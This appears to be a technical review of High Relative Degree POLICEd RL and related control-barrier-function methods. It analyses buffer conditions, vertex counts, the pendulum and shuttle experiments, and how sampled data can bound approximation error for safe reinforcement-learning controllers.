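The HOCBF filter and the dissipation condition agree only at the last state, the only one on the sloping edge. Elsewhere the filter lets a slow cart speed up, while the dissipation condition makes it brake even when it has plenty of room. *High-order Barrier Functions* similarly criticises older barrier certificates as too strong and restrictive because they keep every level set of the barrier function invariant, not just the safe set. When r = 2, the dissipation condition keeps every level set of ψ₁ invariant, so the cart may never use any of the margin it has on entry.

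Recovery from disturbances is weaker too. For a compact safe set, *High-order Barrier Functions* proves that strictly increasing functions make the set asymptotically stable, so a state pushed slightly outside returns to it. With zero gains, the condition does not force the state back. Suppose a gust puts the cart at y = 0.5 with a speed of 0.6, just above the sloping edge, and the policy keeps applying u = −ẏ. The cart passes the wall and tends to y = 1.1. If the HOCBF inequality held with equality and both gains were 1, the cart would overshoot the wall by only about 0.00025 and then come back. A policy that brakes harder than the dissipation condition requires may also recover, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

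### Relative degree three and above

When r is 3 or more, zero gains shrink the protected set itself. The bound ÿ ≤ −βẏ is then part of the buffer's definition, so a state moving toward the limit belongs to the buffer only if it is already slowing down. A cart that is accelerating toward the wall, or moving toward it at constant speed, however slowly, is outside the buffer.

For example, the cart whose actuator lags with τ = 0.2 obeys y⁽³⁾ = 5(u − a), where a is its acceleration. With the same position range, entry speed and β as before, the dissipation condition reduces to u ≤ 0.8a, and the policy u = 0.8a satisfies it. A cart that arrives at y = 0 with speed 0.9 and acceleration −0.92 is inside the buffer, and this policy brings it to rest at about 0.82. If the cart arrives at the same speed with zero acceleration, full braking would stop it at about 0.57, well short of the wall, but the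 theorem gives no guarantee because the cart had not begun to brake before it reached the buffer. The policy must therefore start braking outside the buffer, where the dissipation condition doesn't apply.

The vertex argument doesn't require zero gains. It works with any affine expression on the right-hand side of the condition, and an HOCBF chain with positive linear gains produces one. With all three gains at 1, the lagging cart's acceleration bound becomes

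a ≤ (1 − y) − 2ẏ

and the condition at the vertices becomes

y⁽³⁾ ≤ −2ε + (1 − y) − 3ẏ − 3a

This buffer includes carts that coast into it at any speed below 0.5. With a lower bound of −1 on the acceleration, it has five vertices, as many as the original buffer. The affine policy u = 0.2(1 − y) − 0.6ẏ + 0.4a satisfies the condition, and its commands in the buffer range from −0.8 to 0.6, which the actuator can deliver. This change would also let slow carts get closer to the wall. Bouvier and colleagues don't discuss this change, and they seem to have chosen a single parameter β for simplicity.

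### Counting the vertices

The number of vertices determines how many inequalities the designer must check, and also how much work POLICE does at every training pass. In an appendix to the longer version of their paper, Bouvier and colleagues count them for a buffer with the highest lower bounds that their rules allow. The number is

F_(r+2) × (number of vertices of P)

where F is the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, …, starting from F₀ = 0.

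The sequence appears because each upper bound depends on the coordinate before it. At the outer edge of the triangle, where y is at its lower bound, the speed bounds are 0 and 1, which gives two vertices. At y = 1 the upper speed bound equals the lower one, so there is only one vertex. For r = 3, the coordinates (y, ẏ, ÿ) of the vertices are (0, 0, −1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 0), which form a pyramid with a square base.

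If P is a box, it has 2^(n−r) vertices, and the totals are as follows:

| State variables n | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | Ordinary box, 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 48 | 40 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 768 | 640 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 786,432 | 655,360 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |

For a fixed number of state variables, a higher relative degree slightly reduces the number of vertices. The number grows because each variable unrelated to the constraint doubles it, so the method is practical for the pendulum's four state variables but looks computationally demanding for a humanoid robot.

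A simplex in place of the box would have only n − r + 1 vertices, which cuts the total from 768 to 27 when n = 10 and r = 2. But the simplex has to contain the same states. One that fits around an eight-dimensional unit cube, with a corner at one of the cube's corners, has edges of length 8 along the axes and about 416 times the cube's volume. The plant is likely to be much further from affine over such a large region, so ε would grow and the policy would have to brake harder to meet the condition.

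The Fibonacci count is also a minimum, and a designer may not want the buffer that attains it. For r = 4, that buffer has a lower bound of zero on y⁽³⁾, so it excludes any state in which the deceleration is still increasing. Lowering the bounds admits such states, but it can raise the factor from F_(r+2) to 2^r (from 8 to 16 for r = 4), which gives the same total as an ordinary box.

### Inputs that enter nonlinearly

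An HOCBF filter relies on the input entering the dynamics linearly, because it solves for u at every control step. In Bouvier and colleagues' method, the policy produces u without solving for it at each step, and the designer checks the closed loop before the plant runs. Since the policy is affine on the buffer, y^(r) becomes a function of the state alone. Any curvature in that function adds to ε, whether it comes from the state or the input, and the proof is the same in both cases.

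Suppose the cart brakes with a flap, and its deceleration is the square of the command, so ÿ = −u². On the triangle, the policy u = ẏ gives a deceleration of 0 at the two vertices where the speed is 0, and 1 at the vertex where the speed is 1. This would satisfy the dissipation condition if ε were zero, but at a speed of 0.5 the deceleration is only 0.25, and the braking inequality requires 0.5. The margin 2ε is meant to rule out such policies. On speeds between 0 and 1, the best affine approximation to the square has a largest error of 1/8, so ε = 0.125 and the required decelerations rise to 0.25 and 1.25. For the policy u = ẏ + 0.5, ε is the same and the decelerations at the vertices are 0.25 and 2.25, so it satisfies the condition. Its deceleration, (ẏ + 0.5)², is greater than ẏ at every speed.

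The same plant shows the benefit of defining ε for a single policy. If commands can range from 0 to 2, the older definition, which covers every permitted input, gives ε = 0.5. The condition would then require decelerations of 1 and 2 at the vertices, so the policy u = ẏ + 0.5 would fail the condition even though it is safe.

Bouvier and colleagues write that no CBF method can directly handle their space shuttle, whose input is the angle of attack α. This is true of the methods they cite, but the barrier inequality is well defined however the dynamics depend on the input. A designer who knew the shuttle's equations could search numerically at each step for an angle that satisfies the inequality, though this would be slower and less reliable than solving a quadratic program.

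They also mention the common workaround of making the rate of change of α the input. The dynamics are then affine in the new input, but the relative degree rises from 2 to 3. This would make matters worse for their own method, because the buffer would have to bound the vertical acceleration, which the map T cannot give without the aerodynamic coefficients.

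## The pendulum and space shuttle experiments

Bouvier and colleagues tested High Relative Degree POLICEd RL on two simulated systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a space shuttle coming in to land. The constraint in each system has relative degree two. For each test, they trained one network with an affine buffer and one ordinary network, then compared the trajectories.

### Catching a falling pole

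The first plant is the Inverted Pendulum from Gym, a standard collection of test problems, simulated with the MuJoCo physics engine. The policy receives the cart's position p and velocity ṗ and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity θ̇, and sets the force on the cart. The constraint is θ ≤ 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees from vertical. The force first appears in θ̈, the second derivative of θ, so the relative degree r is 2.

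The buffer begins at 0.1 radians and accepts poles that fall outward at up to 1 rad/s. This gives β = 1/(0.2 − 0.1) = 10 per second, and the speed bound is

θ̇ ≤ 10(0.2 − θ)

The lower speed bound is zero. The cart must be within 0.9 metres of the centre and moving at no more than 1 m/s in either direction. Bouvier and colleagues explained in their earlier paper that the position range must stop short of 1 metre because the simulated state jumps there and no policy can stabilise the pole.

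In the plane of θ and θ̇ the buffer is a triangle, and the cart's two ranges form a rectangle, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 vertices. From sampled states in the buffer and a linear regression on θ̈, Bouvier and colleagues estimated ε = 0.53. The dissipation condition is then

θ̈ ≤ −1.06 − 10θ̇

At the eight vertices where the pole is momentarily still, the policy has to accelerate it back toward vertical at 1.06 rad/s² or more. At the other four, where the pole enters at full speed, the acceleration has to be at least 11.06 rad/s². If the pole followed this rule exactly throughout the buffer, it would stop after 0.23 seconds at 0.175 radians. The theorem guarantees only that θ stays below 0.2, because the approximation error may use up the whole margin at points between the vertices.

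The actuator seems strong enough for this. In the earlier paper's samples, θ̇ rose by as much as 1.03 rad/s in one 0.02-second time step, an acceleration of about 51 rad/s².

Bouvier and colleagues trained both networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They rewarded both networks for keeping the pole upright and encouraged them to meet the dissipation condition at the vertices. The only difference was that POLICE kept one of them affine on the buffer.

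The paper plots the trajectories in the plane of θ and θ̇, as a phase portrait. None of the POLICEd trajectories that enter the buffer cross 0.2 radians, but some of the ordinary network's do. The paper doesn't state how many trajectories were run or how many of the ordinary network's failed.

More seriously, the paper doesn't report the result of the vertex check. The guarantee depends on twelve inequalities, and a table of twelve accelerations would have shown whether the trained policy satisfies them. Bouvier and colleagues instead ask the reader to assume that it does, and then describe what follows. They also give a single value of ε without saying which policy it belongs to.

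Even if all twelve inequalities hold, the pole can lose its protection in two ways. The cart has to accelerate right to catch a pole that leans right, so a cart already moving right at nearly 1 m/s soon exceeds the buffer's limit on ṗ. The pole can also swing back below 0.1 radians and then return faster than 1 rad/s. A pole that pauses inside the buffer and starts falling outward again is still protected, because it re-enters the buffer at zero speed, below the upper bounds.

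### The earlier test of the same limit

Bouvier and colleagues had already tested their relative-degree-one method on this angle limit. The method's guarantee did not cover the limit, because the buffer contained only poles swinging back toward vertical. The researchers started the cart at rest in the centre and the pole at many combinations of θ and θ̇, then recorded how often each policy kept |θ| at or below 0.2. The POLICEd policy succeeded over a region much larger than its buffer, and larger than the region where the ordinary network did.

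The policy's continuity may explain this. The policy had to produce an acceleration of −1.4 rad/s² or lower at the buffer's vertices, including those where the pole is stationary. Because its output cannot change abruptly, it must also brake a pole that is falling outward slowly. If a deceleration of 1.4 rad/s² persisted at higher speeds, it would stop a pole that starts at 0.1 radians with any outward speed up to 0.53 rad/s in time. The earlier theorem does not guarantee that the deceleration persists, and the newer buffer was designed to fix this. At 0.15 radians, for example, the newer buffer includes poles falling outward at up to 0.5 rad/s.

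The earlier experiment is more informative in one respect, because it maps successes and failures over a range of starting states, including those outside the buffer, and tests the limit on both sides. The later paper has neither such a map nor the relative-degree-one policy as a baseline. It is therefore unclear whether the new buffer keeps the pole within its limit from more starting states in practice than the old one did, or only guarantees success from some states where the old policy would have succeeded anyway.

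### Landing the shuttle

The shuttle is the harder plant because its dynamics are strongly nonlinear. Its state consists of the altitude h, the flight-path angle γ (negative in a descent) and the speed v. The input is the angle of attack α, which determines the lift and drag coefficients:

C_L = 2.3 sin²α cos α
C_D = 0.0975 + 0.1819 C_L²

Both forces also grow with the square of the speed. In a footnote, Bouvier and colleagues give the option of using the rate of change of α as the input. They kept α itself as the input, so neither experiment tests a relative degree of three.

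The shuttle starts each run at 500 feet, flying at 300 to 400 ft/s along a path 10 to 30 degrees below horizontal, so it is sinking at 52 to 200 ft/s. A landing counts as soft if the shuttle touches down at no more than 6 ft/s.

The constrained quantity is y = −h with the limit y ≤ 0, which says that the shuttle may not go below the ground. The buffer covers the last 50 feet and accepts descent speeds of up to 100 ft/s, so β = 2 per second and the speed bound is

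descent speed ≤ 2h

A shuttle that starts out descending at 200 ft/s has to lose half that speed in the first 450 feet, where the theorem doesn't apply.

Bouvier and colleagues again trained two PPO policies, each a network with three layers of 128 units. The reward penalised abrupt changes in α during the flight and any altitude or vertical speed remaining at the end. In the phase portrait, every POLICEd trajectory that enters the buffer reaches a descent speed low enough for a soft landing, while the baseline's trajectories hit the ground too fast. Plots of three flights over time show that the POLICEd policy reduces α before landing and touches down in level flight, while the baseline keeps α at its maximum.

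The baseline's failure is odd because its reward already penalised a fast touchdown, so landing slowly was part of the task it was trained for and not only an extra safety requirement. With only one policy of each kind, I can't tell whether the affine buffer helped PPO find a good landing or the ordinary network just had a bad training run.

### The last three feet

The lower speed bound of the shuttle's buffer is 6 ft/s, which breaks the design rule that this bound should be zero or less. The rule keeps the lower bound from crossing the upper bound inside the buffer. Here the upper bound is 2h ft/s at an altitude of h feet, so the two bounds meet at 3 feet, where the buffer ends.

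With a lower bound of zero, the theorem would guarantee that the shuttle never touches the ground, because its altitude inside the buffer could shrink no faster than an exponential decay. With the bound at 6 ft/s, a protected shuttle must leave the buffer by slowing to less than 6 ft/s while still above 3 feet, and it can then land.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover the descent below 3 feet, which is left to the policy. If the shuttle lost all lift at that height while sinking at 6 ft/s, it would hit the ground at about 15 ft/s. This did not happen in the simulations. But Bouvier and colleagues write in the description of their public code that the method guarantees the shuttle will never land faster than 6 ft/s, which is a stronger guarantee than the theorem provides.

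### Corners where the shuttle cannot fly

The choice of coordinates is a larger problem. For the shuttle they are h, ḣ and γ, and the paper defines the buffer as the triangle in h and ḣ combined with a fixed range of γ. Each vertex therefore has both a descent speed and a flight-path angle, which together determine the airspeed through v = ḣ/sin γ.

Some of these pairs describe a shuttle flying too slowly to stay airborne. For example, a descent rate of 6 ft/s on a path 10 degrees below horizontal gives an airspeed of 35 ft/s. The paper's aerodynamic coefficients can be used to compute the greatest upward acceleration that any angle of attack would produce at each vertex, for comparison with the acceleration that the dissipation condition requires when ε = 0. The required acceleration is 200 ft/s² at a descent rate of 100 ft/s and 12 ft/s² at 6 ft/s.

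| Flight-path angle | Airspeed at 100 ft/s descent | Greatest upward acceleration (200 needed) | Airspeed at 6 ft/s descent | Greatest upward acceleration (12 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30° | 200 ft/s | 11 ft/s² | 12 ft/s | −32 ft/s² |
| −10° | 576 ft/s | 340 ft/s² | 35 ft/s | −31 ft/s² |
| −1.7° | 3,371 ft/s | about 12,400 ft/s² | 202 ft/s | 13 ft/s² |

No policy can meet the condition at every vertex unless the whole range of γ lies within about 1.7 degrees of level flight. Even without drag, a shuttle that starts at 400 ft/s can't exceed about 435 ft/s by the time it reaches 50 feet. At that speed and a 1.7-degree angle, it sinks at 13 ft/s. So the theorem could cover entries at up to 13 ft/s, far below the 100 ft/s the buffer was designed for, and any allowance for ε would lower that limit further.

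Bouvier and colleagues report neither the range of γ nor the value of ε for this experiment. If their code uses a region of a different shape, the paper doesn't describe it. Under the published definition, training succeeded in producing soft landings, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

The problem looks fixable. If the third coordinate were the airspeed v instead of γ, every vertex would describe a shuttle at a realistic speed. The map would still need only geometry, since sin γ = ḣ/v, and it would be invertible in level flight too. The buffer would also have to be deeper. At 300 ft/s the shuttle can accelerate upward at about 69 ft/s², so an entry speed of 100 ft/s requires a buffer nearly 150 feet deep instead of 50, again before any allowance for ε.

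### How strong the evidence is

The experiments show that PPO can train a network with an affine buffer on two nonlinear plants, and that the trained network works as intended in the plotted runs. This was not certain in advance, because the buffer restricts the network and the vertex condition competes with the reward.

The experiments provide weaker evidence for the guarantee. A policy that meets the theorem's conditions should produce a phase portrait without violations, but so could one that fails them slightly and happens to behave well on the plotted trajectories. The paper also doesn't report the number of runs, so a reader can't bound the violation rate, as they can from the 500 episodes reported for the robot-arm test of the relative-degree-one method.

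The two systems also don't test the harder claims. They have four and three state variables, too few for the growth in the number of vertices to become a burden. The paper proves the parts of the construction specific to r ≥ 3 but doesn't test them experimentally.

PPO without the affine region is the only baseline. Constrained Policy Optimization and the learned barrier function from the arm test could also have run on the pendulum. A high-order barrier filter could have too, since the equations for a pole on a cart are well known. The filter would have the unfair advantage of using the model, but the comparison would show how much performance the black-box method loses.

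Researchers have meanwhile tested barrier filters on real machines. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) tests one on a walking robot. In simulation, the learned policy alone broke torque limits 3.14 times per second, and with the filter there were no violations. On the hardware, some joint-velocity violations remained despite the filter. Knoedler, Alonso-Mora and colleagues flew a real quadcopter using a barrier method for constraints of high relative degree.

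No one appears to have replicated High Relative Degree POLICEd RL or tested it on hardware since its publication. The public code covers only the pendulum and the shuttle, but someone else could use it to check the twelve pendulum vertices in an afternoon.

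## What sampled data can prove about a black-box system

Checking the twelve pendulum vertices would verify only part of what the theorem requires. The bound ε on how far the closed loop departs from an affine function must also hold at every state in the buffer, but Bouvier and colleagues got the pendulum's value, 0.53, from a regression on sampled states. Neither of their papers reports how many samples they used or how they derived 0.53 from the fit.

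### From a fitted line to a bound

The second omission matters because regression minimises the average squared error, while the theorem concerns the largest error. For example, under the policy u = ẏ, the cart with the flap brake decelerates at ẏ², and the least-squares line through that curve for speeds between 0 and 1 is ẏ − 1/6. The smallest valid ε, which comes from the best possible line, is 0.125. The least-squares line has a root-mean-square error of 0.075, which underestimates this ε by 40 per cent, and a largest error of 0.167, which overestimates it by a third. A linear program can find the line that minimises the largest error over the samples, which avoids most of the overestimate.

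Even the largest error in a sample can underestimate the true maximum, because a continuous function can match an affine function at every sampled state and differ from it in between. For example, the policy u = −ẏ meets the dissipation condition with ε = 0 at all three vertices of the rescaled cart's triangle. Suppose the track also has a short, steep ramp between y = 0.505 and y = 0.515 that pushes the cart toward the wall with an average acceleration of 5. If the designer samples positions 0.02 apart, including 0.50 and 0.52, an affine function fits the data perfectly, so the estimate of ε is zero. Without the ramp, a cart that enters at speed 0.95 would settle at y = 0.95. The ramp raises its speed from 0.445 to about 0.54, so the cart passes the wall at y = 1 and settles at about 1.05.

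No finite dataset can rule out such a ramp. With finer sampling, an undetected ramp must be narrower, but a ramp half as wide that pushes twice as hard adds the same speed. Manganaris and colleagues call the search for counterexamples *falsification* and class it among methods that find errors well but give weaker assurance than verification.

The buffer width in *POLICEd RL* has the same weakness, since it comes from the largest step in a random sample.

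### Overestimating ε

In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier and colleagues prove that any number above the smallest valid ε is also valid, so an overestimate preserves the guarantee. They state that the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low, and they leave open how to find an upper bound in high-dimensional systems.

A larger ε makes the condition harder to satisfy. If the buffer has width w and the cart can brake with deceleration a, the entry speed can be at most √(w(a − 2ε)). For the rescaled cart and a buffer of width 1, that limit falls from 1 at ε = 0 to 0.71 at ε = 0.25 and 0 at ε = 0.5, where no approaching cart can satisfy the condition. For the pendulum, doubling ε would raise the largest required acceleration by only about a tenth, to a level that seems well within what the actuator can produce.

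The advice to overestimate ε does not specify a margin. In the ramp example the estimate is zero, so multiplying it by a safety factor still gives zero. The smallest valid ε there is half the ramp's peak push, so at least 2.5. With that value, a cart at rest would need a deceleration of 5 to meet the condition, five times what its brakes can deliver. With a correct ε, the designer would have seen that this buffer cannot work on this track.

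### Covering the buffer with samples

To turn samples into a bound, the designer must assume something about how fast the function can change between them. The usual assumption is that the error of the fit changes by at most a *Lipschitz constant* L times the distance between two states. If every state in the buffer lies within a distance ϱ of some sample, the error anywhere in the buffer is at most the largest sampled error plus Lϱ. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys this literature and gives the general theorem that a condition holds everywhere if it holds at every sample with a margin of Lϱ. The conclusion is certain when the plant is deterministic and the samples form a grid.

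Suppose the designer rescales each state variable to run from 0 to 1 and places a sample at the centre of every cell of a grid with spacing h. If the distance used to define L is the largest difference in any one variable, then ϱ = h/2. With L = 5 and h = 0.02, the correction Lϱ is 0.05. If the pendulum had this L and a largest sampled error of 0.53, ε would rise only to 0.58.

The number of samples needed becomes impractical as the dimension grows. This grid has 50 points per variable, which makes 50⁴ = 6.25 million points in four dimensions and about 2.4 × 10²⁰ in twelve. A simulator that runs 100,000 queries a second would take about a minute to cover the first grid and 77 million years to cover the second. Samari and colleagues use straight-line distance, which requires even more points because the corners of a cell are then farther from its centre. Keeping the same correction takes 100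 million points in four dimensions and nearly 8 × 10²⁶ in twelve.

The designer also has to know L. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known constant, which need not be tight, and defends this by citing methods that estimate it from data. But *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates a constant by comparing sampled pairs of states, and notes that this yields only a lower bound. Such an estimate has the same gap as the estimate of ε. In the ramp example, the true L is at least 2,000, but the sampled errors are all zero, so the estimate of L is zero.

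Physical knowledge is a better source for the Lipschitz constant L, and an affine policy helps because the designer can read its slope directly from the network. Gaussian-process models replace L with a different smoothness assumption and return a confidence bound. Plants with sudden contacts have no Lipschitz constant because their dynamics jump, so no grid can bound their error in this way. The definition of ε still covers such discontinuities, as Bouvier and colleagues remark about the pendulum's jump at the end of its track.

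For a smooth plant, a bound on curvature would be more useful still. Suppose the second derivative of the closed loop's y^(r) never exceeds M in magnitude in any direction, and every state in the buffer is within R of its centre. Then the tangent approximation at the centre has an error of at most MR²/2. This bound is a valid ε and requires no samples. Halving the buffer's dimensions would cut it to a quarter. For a black box, though, M may be even harder to justify than L.

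### Random samples

A designer who knows nothing about smoothness can still prove a weaker, probabilistic bound on the error. After fitting the affine function, the designer draws fresh states uniformly at random from the buffer and records the largest error. The chance that N draws all miss the worst 0.1 per cent of the buffer is 0.999^N, which falls below 1 per cent at N = 4,603. So after 4,603 draws, the designer can say with 99 per cent confidence that the error exceeds the largest one recorded in at most 0.1 per cent of the buffer's volume.

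This number does not depend on the dimension. The calculation is the simplest case of the *scenario approach*, which replaces a condition on infinitely many states with the same condition on random samples. In the general theorem that Samari and colleagues present, every coefficient chosen on the same sample raises the required number. Using one sample both to fit an affine function of four state variables, by minimising its largest error, and to bound that error would take about 13,100 draws. With a separate sample, raising the confidence to 99.9999 per cent takes only about 13,800 draws, but cutting the excepted volume to a tenth multiplies the number of draws by ten.

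The buffer theorem requires ε to hold at every state, so showing that it holds over 99.9 per cent of the volume is not enough. The ramp covers about 1 per cent of the triangle, and 4,603 random draws would almost certainly find it. But if the ramp were a hundred times narrower and steeper, the draws would have a 64 per cent chance of missing it, even though it would add the same speed and every cart that gets past y = 0.51 would still have to cross it.

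Sampling whole trajectories avoids the mismatch between volume and trajectories. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) gives a bound for this case. If 1,000 runs from random starting states all stay safe, then with 99.999 per cent confidence, a new run has at most about a 1.1 per cent chance of a violation. The bound holds for runs of the same length from the same distribution of starting states. Because it is probabilistic, it does not guarantee that a hard constraint will be met. Samari and colleagues likewise caution that scenario guarantees in general cannot exclude rare but critical violations.

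Random samples combined with a Lipschitz constant give an error bound at every state, but only with the stated confidence. If the error at one state were far above the largest one sampled, the error at all nearby states would be above it too, and that neighbourhood would fill more than the 0.1 per cent of the volume where the error can exceed the sampled maximum. In a four-dimensional unit cube with L = 5, the bound is the largest error from the 4,603 draws plus 0.89. Reducing the 0.89 to 0.05 would take about 460 million draws, compared with 6.25 million points on the grid, because random samples leave gaps that a grid does not.

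### A bound for one policy or for all of them

*POLICEd RL* defines ε over every permitted input, so the designer can compute it once, before training, and use it for any policy. The samples must then cover the inputs as well as the states. With 50 points per variable, including the pendulum's one input increases the grid from 6.25 million points to 312.5 million. The robot arm has ten state variables and seven inputs, so its grid would have about 7.6 × 10²⁸ points.

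The later definition covers only the policy's own inputs, so the number of dimensions stays at n, but the bound applies only to that policy. A sensible compromise is to train with a rough estimate and compute a proper bound only for the finished policy. If that policy fails the vertex check, training resumes and the designer has to compute the bound again.

With random sampling, each attempt also needs new samples. If training continues on the old ones, the policy can adapt to them, and the 0.999^N calculation no longer applies. Repeated attempts also lower the overall confidence. A designer who may test up to 20 policies and wants 99 per cent confidence overall can require 99.95 per cent for each test, which raises the sample size per test from 4,603 states to 7,598.

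### Is checking the vertices cheap?

Bouvier and colleagues present the vertex check as the main saving of their method. Without an affine policy, they write, the designer would have to enforce the dissipation condition throughout the buffer, at a prohibitive computational cost. The number of vertices is indeed small compared with the number of grid points:

| State variables | Vertices of the buffer (r = 2) | Grid points, 50 per variable |
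|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6.25 million |
| 6 | 48 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 768 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| 12 | 3,072 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |

But the vertex check is conclusive only if the designer has a valid ε. If ε comes from a grid, the designer has already queried the closed loop at every grid point and can use the same data to check the braking inequality y^(r) ≤ −βy^(r−1) directly, without needing vertices, ε or an affine policy. If the inequality holds at every grid point with a margin of Lh/2, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the difference between its two sides, it holds throughout the buffer.

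The grid check can also accept more policies than the vertex check. For the flap cart with β = 1 and the policy u = ẏ + c, the braking inequality is (ẏ + c)² ≥ ẏ, which holds at every speed if c is at least 0.25. A grid with L = 5 and h = 0.02 adds a margin of 0.05 and accepts c = 0.3. The vertex check requires c to be at least 0.5, even with the exact ε of 0.125, so it makes the cart brake harder than necessary.

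Some of the margin in the vertex check is there because the theorem does not use the fitted affine model, only its error. A designer who keeps the model can test the fitted value of y^(r) at each vertex v:

fitted y^(r) ≤ −ε − βv_r

This skips the first step of the proof, which uses one ε to get from the measured rates at the vertices to the fitted ones, so the margin falls from 2ε to ε. For the pendulum, the fitted acceleration would have to be at most −0.53 − 10θ̇, whereas the published condition requires a measured acceleration of at most −1.06 − 10θ̇. The regression already produces the fitted model, and the linear program in *POLICEd RL* already uses the smaller margin.

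How much this saves depends on the error at the vertices. The flap cart brakes harder than the model there by the full ε, so keeping the model saves nothing and c must still be at least 0.5. If the curvature had the opposite sign and the cart braked less hard than the model by ε at every vertex, the measured rates would need no margin.

The affine region is therefore more useful during training than in the final proof. The designer can use twelve queries after each update to check whether the pendulum policy still passes, and a grid search would be far too slow for that. The vertex check saves almost no work for a single finished policy when ε comes from a grid, but it keeps its advantage when ε comes from physical knowledge or when one bound over all inputs serves many policies.

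### Certificates fitted to data

The direct check resembles the standard procedure in research on *barrier certificates*. In its simplest form, a barrier certificate is a function of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never increases along a trajectory. No trajectory can then lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. To find such a function for a black box, researchers choose its coefficients to minimise the largest violation of these conditions over the samples. They then use a Lipschitz margin or the scenario theorem to account for the states between samples.

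Rickard and colleagues compared the two options. For a simulated electric motor with two state variables, a Lipschitz-based method needed 257,149 samples and about 12 minutes to find a certificate that covers every trajectory, with 99 per cent confidence. Their own scenario-based method needed 1,000 trajectories and less than a second, but its guarantee allows a 1 per cent risk of violation. On a plant with four state variables, the Lipschitz-based method would have guaranteed a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ even with 10¹⁹ samples. The scenario-based method bounded the risk at about 2 per cent with 1,000 trajectories, and did as well on a plant with eight variables.

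If only a bound on the risk is needed, a certificate is not always worth computing. On another two-variable plant, Rickard and colleagues' method took about two hours to produce a certificate with a risk bound of 4.4 per cent. Checking directly whether the 1,000 trajectories were safe gave a bound of 1.1 per cent in six seconds. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is still useful as a step toward designing controllers.

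Knowing the plant's structure can reduce the data needed much further. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) treats a large network as many small subsystems and sets a Lipschitz margin for each. If a plant with twelve variables split into three subsystems of four, the three grids would need 18.75 million points in total, ignoring the variables that couple the subsystems. A robot arm is harder to divide this way because its joints all affect one another.

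Linearity is a stronger assumption and reduces the data needed even further. Samari and colleagues describe how noise-free data from a single experiment can represent a linear closed loop exactly. The experiment needs at least as many time steps as there are state variables and inputs combined, and its data must be varied enough to separate their effects. For four state variables and one input, five steps can be enough.

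*Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues, 2025) assumes polynomial dynamics and does not require measurements of the full state. The method starts from a prior distribution over models, updates it with input and output data, and draws sample models from the result. If a candidate certificate also passes a test on additional samples, it is valid for the true system with high probability. That probability depends on the prior. If the prior contains only low-degree polynomials, no sampled model will include anything like the ramp, and the test cannot detect it.

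## Barrier conditions built on a learned model

Data can also supply the terms that a barrier filter lacks on a black-box system. The designer fits a model of f and g, bounds its error, and tightens the HOCBF inequality by that bound. For the rescaled cart with both gains equal to 1, the inequality is ÿ ≤ −2ẏ + (1 − y). If the model predicts ÿ to within D, the filter enforces

predicted ÿ ≤ −2ẏ + (1 − y) − D

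and the true acceleration then satisfies the original inequality. The filter can correct any policy, so the network doesn't have to be affine anywhere. The difficulty is finding a D that is both valid and small enough for the brakes.

### A Gaussian process over f and g

In *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics*, Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues derive the margin from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Its *kernel* sets how strongly the values at two states correlate, and so how fast the function tends to vary. Conditioning the process on measurements gives a mean prediction and a variance at every state, with the variance small near the data and returning to its prior value far from them.

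The plant must have the control-affine form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The designer doesn't know f or g, but does know the relative degree and a suitable barrier function h. Khojasteh and colleagues justify this assumption with the example of robotics, where engineers commonly know the type of machine but not its mass or moments of inertia.

For relative degree one, the method works as follows:

1. Combine f and g into one matrix F = [f g], so that ẋ = Fū with ū = (1, u). Sensors only ever show the sum f + gu, so an error in one estimate goes with an error in the other, and a single process has to model both. With 12 state variables and four inputs, the full covariance matrix would be 60 × 60. The method builds it from a 12 × 12 matrix A and a 5 × 5 matrix B.
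2. Condition the process on recorded states, inputs and rates of change. This gives a mean M for F and an updated B at the current state.
3. Compute the distribution of the barrier condition ψ₁ = ∇h·Fū + α(h). It is linear in F and therefore Gaussian, with mean ∇h·Mū + α(h) and variance (ūᵀBū)(∇hᵀA∇h).
4. Choose the cheapest input for which ψ₁ is at least ζ with probability p. This is a *chance constraint*, and it amounts to requiring that the mean exceed ζ by z standard deviations, where z is 2.33 for p = 99 per cent.

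The variance in step 3 depends on the input. A command much larger than any in the data has an uncertain effect, so it needs a larger margin.

The number ζ accounts for the state's movement between control updates, while the input stays fixed. A theorem gives the longest time the controller may hold the input. For example, if the Lipschitz constants, the gradient bound and the speed of the state are all 1, then with ζ = 0.1 the controller may hold the input for up to 0.049 time units.

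### What changes at relative degree two

When r = 2, the inequality contains the product ∇(L_f h)·(f + gu). The term L_f h = ∇h·f is linear in f, so it is still a Gaussian process. Its gradient is too, because differentiation is linear, and the second derivatives of the kernel give the gradient's covariance. But f + gu is also uncertain, and the product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian.

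Khojasteh and colleagues can still compute the mean and variance of the product. The mean includes the covariance between the two factors, so inserting the average model into the inequality would give the wrong value. For higher r, they suggest estimating the mean and variance by random sampling.

Without a known distribution, the Gaussian multiplier z no longer applies. They replace it with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and variance. The constraint becomes

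mean − ζ ≥ √(p/(1 − p)) × standard deviation

The mean is affine in u and the variance is quadratic in u, so the filter has to solve a program with a quadratic constraint instead of the usual quadratic program.

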